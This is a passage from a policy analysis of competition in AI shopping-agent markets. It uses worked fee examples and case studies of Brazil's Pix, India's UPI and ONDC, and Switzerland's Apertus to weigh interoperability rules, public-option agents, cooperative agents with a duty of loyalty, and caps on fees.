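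Whether forced sharing discourages investment depends on what rivals pay. Suppose a new phone feature would cost Google $100 million to build. Google would gain $70 million because the feature would make Android more attractive to buyers, and another $60 million because it would give Gemini an advantage over other assistants. Google would build the feature if it didn't have to share it. If it had to share the feature for free, Gemini's advantage would disappear and Google would lose $30 million. If rivals together paid $30 million, Google would break even and their assistants could use the feature too. The Android order doesn't allow such a charge, although the order on search data does.

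Free access can still be the better rule when the feature already exists, or when the gatekeeper would build it anyway to sell more phones. It also encourages rivals to invest, because it lowers the risk that they build an assistant Android users can't fully use. The Bruegel paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) judged the draft Android rules well targeted and predicted that they would strengthen incentives to innovate. Which effect is larger will depend on how many new features Google withholds and how many capable rivals appear, and neither will be clear before the changes take effect in 2027.

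Some companies that gain free access to WhatsApp need it more than others. Before the Commission issued its order, ICLE noted that some of the assistants trying to reach WhatsApp users, such as Luzia and Zapia, came from small companies with no other route to users, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity had other routes. The order helps OpenAI, which already has the most popular assistant, as well as the start-ups. This doesn't justify the ban, because the largest assistant may also be the strongest competitor to Meta's. But free access for every rival may reduce concentration less than its supporters hope.

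### Which rents openness reaches

Interoperability rules and open protocols are most effective against access charges, such as the $5.33 per purchase that the marketplace in an earlier example could demand from agent providers. A rule requiring the marketplace to admit agents at cost would remove that charge. If the agents could also see members' prices and place orders, they would tend to reduce the $4 of rent in the marketplace's $12 fee.

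The Android order could also reduce the rent that comes from linked services. In the earlier Gmail example, equal access would mean that a user left Google's agent once it cost them more than $20 a year, rather than $35. But the order still lets phone makers choose a default assistant and sell that position, so Google could pay to be the agent that most people never replace.

Interoperability rules and open protocols would do little to lower the fees that agent providers charge sellers, and opening marketplaces may even increase them. Suppose a seller earns $30 a sale after paying a marketplace $12, and would lose 60% of its sales to an agent's users if it left the agent. It would pay the agent's provider up to $18 a sale to stay. If competition from opening the marketplace cut the marketplace's fee to $8 and the seller kept its price the same, it would earn $34 a sale and pay the provider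 up to $20.40. The provider could therefore take $2.40 of the $4 reduction in the marketplace's fee.

Requiring the provider to list every seller would not prevent this, since a seller gains little from being listed if the agent always recommends somebody else. A ban on price-parity rules would help more, because sellers could charge less through agents with low fees. But the DMA's ban applies only to designated intermediation services, such as marketplaces. If the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a virtual assistant, OpenAI could still demand that sellers charge no less through any other agent, unless general competition law prohibited it.

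## Whether a public option would hold private fees down

Access rules put little direct pressure on the fees that agent providers charge sellers. A public option, a service that the state offers or pays for alongside private ones, might do more by giving buyers and sellers an alternative. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues for a public option in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*. He wants it to counterbalance corporate AI, not replace it, and compares it to public roads and the federal postal system.

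### How a cheap public agent limits a better private one

Suppose a shop needs to receive $99 for a pair of shoes after fees. A public agent charges 1%, so the shop can sell the shoes through it for $100. A private agent gets sizes right more often and handles returns better, which buyers value at $4 a purchase, so they will pay up to $104 for the shoes through that agent. Since the shop still needs $99, the private agent can charge at most $5, or 4.8% of the price.

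| How much less the public agent is worth to the buyer | Highest price through the private agent | Highest private fee |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | 1.0% |
| $1 | $101 | 2.0% |
| $4 | $104 | 4.8% |
| $10 | $110 | 10.0% |
| $20 | $120 | 17.5% |

The public agent can hold private fees down even if very few people use it. Every buyer may prefer the private agent if it charges slightly less than 4.8%, but the private agent would lose them if it charged 18%, the ceiling in the earlier shoe shop example. The public agent's market share is therefore a poor measure of its success. It still has to be ready to serve people who leave the private agent, and someone has to fund that capacity.

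A public option limits private fees less when buyers differ in how much they value the private agent's extra quality. Suppose half of 100 buyers value it at $4 and half at $10, and each purchase costs the provider $1.50. With a $5 fee, the provider keeps all 100 buyers and earns $350 above cost. With an $11 fee, it keeps only 50 but earns $475, so it would choose the higher fee.

All of this requires sellers to show a lower price to users of the cheaper agent. Suppose a price-parity rule forbids that and the private agent charges 18%. The shop has to ask about $121 through both agents to receive $99 from a sale through the private one. It would receive almost $120 from a sale through the public agent, but the buyer pays $121 either way and has no reason to accept worse service. Cutting the public fee from 1% to zero would not attract any buyers. The result is the same if sellers are free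 to set two prices but set only one.

The public agent could get around the rule by also charging shops an 18% fee and refunding about $20 of it to the buyer. Private agents would then have to offer similar refunds, which would reduce their rent. But shops would still pay 18%, and people who buy without an agent would still pay the higher price.

### What a state could offer

The Roosevelt Institute (2026), an American think tank, uses "public option" for a range of arrangements in which the government is directly involved in providing a good or service. Its examples are childcare, electric vehicles and banking. In agent commerce, a state could intervene at four points, and each would put downward pressure on a different charge.

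| Public option | Example | Private charge it competes with | What private companies would still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models and computing power | Switzerland's Apertus | What an agent's developer pays for a model | The agent, its users and its ranking |
| Payment system | Brazil's Pix, India's UPI | Card and wallet fees | Payment apps, and every step before payment |
| Commerce network | India's ONDC | Marketplace commissions | The apps that buyers and sellers use, and delivery |
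| Agent with a duty of loyalty | None on a large scale | The agent provider's fee | Shops and marketplaces |

Most public-AI proposals concern models and computing power. Harvard's Ash Center defines public AI to include cloud infrastructure, data and model development, along with utility-style regulation of private companies. A working example is the model Apertus, which the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Anyone may download it, inspect its training and build on it.

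A free public model lowers the cost of entering the agent market, but the fee in the shoe shop example depends little on the provider's costs. If the model saved a provider $1 a purchase, the provider could still charge the shop $18 and keep the extra dollar. The fee would fall only if new companies used the model to win users, which is harder than entering the market.

*Public ownership of AI* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of companies such as OpenAI, with the proceeds going into a public wealth fund. This would share the rent with the public without reducing it. The shop would still pay $18 a sale, and the government would have a financial reason to keep the fee high.

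### Pix: a public system that most Brazilians use

Brazil's central bank owns and runs Pix, a payment system it launched in November 2020. A customer scans a code or enters the recipient's key, such as a phone number, and the money arrives within seconds. Pix is free for individuals, as the consumer institute Idec notes in *Desafios do Pix e Gov.br*. In December 2025, 148 million people (about 86% of Brazilian adults) and 12 million companies sent or received a Pix payment, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025). Payments from people to businesses grew from 6% of Pix transactions in 2020 to 43% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Pix handled 44 billion transactions, 55.2% of the country's total, as Yamakami (2026) reports in *Pix supera cartões e concentra 55,2% das transações no Brasil*.

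Shops pay much less for Pix than for cards. In 2022 the Bank for International Settlements put the average cost of Pix to merchants at 0.22% of the sale. Card fees averaged 2.10% for credit and 1.08% for debit in late 2025, according to Monitor do Mercado's *Pagamentos crescem 14% e somam R$ 68,2 trilhões no Brasil*.

There is less evidence that Pix made cards cheaper. The average credit card fee fell from 2.29% to 2.10% between 2024 and 2025, but the part that goes to the customer's bank rose slightly, to 1.71%, so the reduction must have come from the companies that process payments for shops. Competition among them could explain it just as well as Pix could. The debit fee fell by only 0.02 percentage points, although a debit card does much the same job as Pix.

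Pix appears to have saved shops money mainly by replacing other payments, and less, if at all, by forcing private fees down. The number of credit card payments still grew by 9.4% in a year, while debit card payments were flat. Many customers value credit cards more than Pix because credit cards let them borrow and often earn rewards. Similarly, a basic public agent might take over routine purchases but have little effect on what private agents charge for arranging a holiday.

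Brazilian law has let shops charge different prices for different payment methods since 2017, so sellers can reward customers for using Pix. In a survey published by Banco Central do Brasil (2023), 65% of shops encouraged customers to use Pix, but only 27% offered a benefit such as a discount or free delivery. Permission to set different prices is therefore not enough to make most sellers do so. Agents might help by asking for the discount on every purchase.

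The central bank also depends on private companies to reach users. In 2025, people could make contactless Pix payments only on Android phones, and only one of the main digital wallets offered them. The bank says Pix is open to any operating system and attributes the restriction to private companies. A public shopping agent would have the same problem if a phone maker withheld features that its own agent used.

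An outside app can already start a Pix payment with the customer's consent, and an agent could pay the same way. Such payments rose from 7.4 million in 2024 to 64.5 million in 2025, largely because one established company added them to its wallet. But a public payment system handles only the payment step. In the $100 shoe purchase, it could replace most of the $3 that went to payment companies, but the marketplace would still take $12 and the agent provider $4.

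### UPI: free payments through two dominant apps

India's Unified Payments Interface, or UPI, lets any approved app move money between accounts at different banks. The National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit owned by banks, runs it under the central bank's supervision. UPI handled 24.72 billion payments in November 2026 and accounted for 86.7% of India's payment transactions in the first half of that year, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026).

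Most of these payments go through two private apps. In October 2026 PhonePe had 45.1% of the volume and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026). Their combined share of 77% was down from 85.1% two years earlier. In 2020 NPCI announced that no app could have more than 30%, and that an app that reached the limit would have to stop accepting new users. NPCI has postponed the deadline for complying twice and will probably do so again this month. PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, says his company's share does not deter rivals, because 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI.

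Yet neither app can charge merchants heavily, because the apps do not set the fee. Merchants have paid nothing for ordinary UPI payments since January 2020. In September 2026 the government announced a fee of 0.4% on merchant payments above 2,000 rupees, capped at 300 rupees. Mondal (2026) reports in *Centre sets 0.4% fee on UPI merchant payments above Rs 2,000* that more than 95% of merchant payments would remain free and that apps may not add a platform fee. On a 10,000-rupee sale, a merchant would pay 40 rupees, and the app would receive 20% of that, or 8 rupees, according to The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026).

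UPI also removes the competitive bottleneck. A shop displays one code that customers can pay from any UPI app, so PhonePe cannot demand a fee for access to its users. Unlike payment apps, agents also choose the shop. If PhonePe could send a customer who wanted shoes to one of ten shops, those shops would have a reason to pay PhonePe even if payments were free. An agent version of UPI would have to address how agents rank shops as well as how they connect to them.

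Free payments may also protect the leading apps. Business Standard reports that supporters of the merchant fee expected it to give smaller apps money to spend on winning customers. Without the fee, an app must earn money elsewhere, such as from loans or advertising, which is easier for a company that already has hundreds of millions of users. A public agent service that paid private apps nothing could favour Google in the same way.

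### ONDC: a public network for buying goods

The Indian government backed the Open Network for Digital Commerce, or ONDC, to do for shopping what UPI had done for payments. A non-profit company set up at the end of 2021 runs the network. On Amazon, the buyer and the seller both have to use Amazon. On ONDC, a purchase can involve several companies:

1. The buyer searches in one company's app.
2. The app sends the request across the network to sellers who joined through other companies' apps.
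3. The buyer chooses an offer and pays.
4. The seller ships the goods, or a delivery company on the network collects them.

A seller that lists its products once can reach the users of every buyer app. This should weaken marketplaces such as Amazon and Flipkart, because a seller could leave one app without losing its customers. It should also help small shops that can't afford marketplace commissions.

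ONDC has remained small. It handled about 14 million orders in October 2024, while UPI, at its November 2026 rate, handles that many payments in about 25 minutes. Fewer than half of the ONDC orders were for retail goods, and many of the rest were taxi and auto-rickshaw rides. Indian newspapers reported that monthly retail orders then fell from about 6.5 million to 4.6 million by February 2025, after the network reduced its subsidies for discounts.

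Goods are harder to standardise than payments. A rupee is the same in every app, but sellers describe the same shirt in different ways, run out of stock and ship late. When an order goes wrong on ONDC, the companies running the buyer's app, the seller's app and the delivery may blame one another. Several companies also share the income from each sale, and each may add its own margin. Established marketplaces, meanwhile, can pay for discounts and fast delivery out of their other income.

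Agents might make a network like ONDC work better by interpreting inconsistent catalogues, comparing apps and following up on late parcels. But they would not give the buyer a single company responsible for the whole order, which is part of what a marketplace's fee pays for. A public network for agents would probably need a common refund guarantee as well as a common technical standard.

### An agent with a duty of loyalty

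A public body, a cooperative or a trustee could also run the agent itself. A duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, would require the operator to act only in the user's interest and forbid secret commissions. In the earlier scoring rule, this means a weight of 1 on the user. A cooperative belongs to its members, so they could replace managers who broke the duty. A trustee could be a separate company or charity that users could sue.

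Such an agent needs many users to be affordable. Suppose a cooperative spends $40 million a year on developing and maintaining its agent, plus $1.50 for each purchase it handles. If members make 20 purchases a year, the full cost per member is $70 a year with one million members and $34 with ten million.

Members would compare this $70 with a private agent that charges them nothing directly but charges sellers $18 a purchase. If sellers avoided that fee on sales to cooperative members and passed on $10 of the saving, each member would save $200 a year on 20 purchases and come out $130 ahead. If sellers charged everyone the same, members would get only better advice for their $70. A loyal agent, like a cheap public one, therefore depends on sellers being free to charge less through it.

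A legal duty also does not give the agent access to shops. Amazon could block a cooperative's agent on the same grounds as Muse. Users would still need audits to know whether the agent fulfilled its duty.

### Objections to a public agent

The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) opposes the journalist Ezra Klein's proposal for a public-option AI model, partly because people are sceptical of the government's ability to regulate AI. If a public agent fell further behind private ones, it would restrain their fees less. In the first example, the highest private fee rises from 4.8% to 10% when the quality gap grows from $4 to $10. Supporters can reply that routine purchases, such as reordering printer ink, do not require the best model. A public agency could also rent a leading private model, though it would then depend on one of the companies whose fees it was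 meant to restrain.

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, questions whether AI companies need the discipline of a public option. In *The national security case for public AI*, he disputes a claim by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, that these companies face little competition. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), he also asks what would stop innovation from moving to countries without utility-style regulation. The second objection applies less to a voluntary public agent, which would not restrict private companies. The first is stronger, because if competition already kept providers' rents low, a public agent could still lower sellers' fees but would have little rent to remove.

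Taxpayers may have to cover a public agent's losses. If each purchase cost $1.50 to handle, an agent that charged 1% would lose 50 cents on every $100 sale, or $50 million on 100 million sales. The subsidy could also drive out private agents that were cheaper to run. A public agent that charged its full cost would avoid both problems and still limit private fees, though at a slightly higher level.

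India shows how hard it is to start charging for a free public service. The government long rejected UPI fees, according to Mondal's *The art and science behind UPI transaction fee* (2026), although banks and payment companies complained that free payments were unsustainable. When it announced a fee, opposition parties called it a tax and traders objected. NPCI postponed it from October 15 until after Diwali, and the fee was still not in force at the end of November.

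State surveillance is a more serious worry for an agent than for a payment system. A payment record shows that someone spent $40 at a pharmacy, while an agent's record may show the symptoms they described. The state could reduce the risk by keeping the records on the user's device, or by letting a cooperative it does not control run the agent. Private agents do not remove the risk, since governments can demand data from companies.

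Officials could also press a public agent to favour domestic sellers or to leave out products they disapprove of. Published ranking rules and independent management would make this harder. Users could switch to a private agent if they noticed the bias, which is a good reason to keep the public one optional. But they may not notice it, for the same reasons they may miss commercial steering.

### Capping fees instead

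A government could cap fees directly without running a service of its own. Since December 2015, the European Union has capped interchange, the part of the card fee that goes to the customer's bank. Brazil's 1.71% average for credit cards is more than five times the European limit of 0.3%. Unlike a public option, a cap works even if sellers charge everyone the same price.

However, a cap on one charge does not control the others. Britain kept the EU's limits on interchange fees after Brexit. Its payments regulator found in 2021 that small and medium-sized shops had, on average, received little or none of the reduction, because the companies that process their payments kept it. The regulator later found that Visa and Mastercard had raised their own fees, which the limits don't cover, by at least a quarter in real terms since 2017. An agent provider under a cap on commissions could similarly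 sell more advertising or charge shops for access to its data.

A fee cap is also harder to set for agents than for cards. A 5% cap that barely covered the assumed cost of handling a $30 purchase would allow a $1,500 fee on a $30,000 car. A cap in dollars would suit the car better, but might be too low for an agent that spent weeks negotiating the price.

EU regulators looked beyond banks' costs and asked what fee would leave a shop indifferent between a card payment and cash. They could ask a similar question about agents. If an agent's order saved a shop $3 in advertising and customer support compared with a direct order, a $3 fee would leave the shop no worse off. But the savings would shrink as agents replaced direct visits, because a shop with few direct customers would have nothing to compare the agent's orders with. A public agent with published accounts would give the regulator another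 guide to a reasonable fee, even if few people used it.
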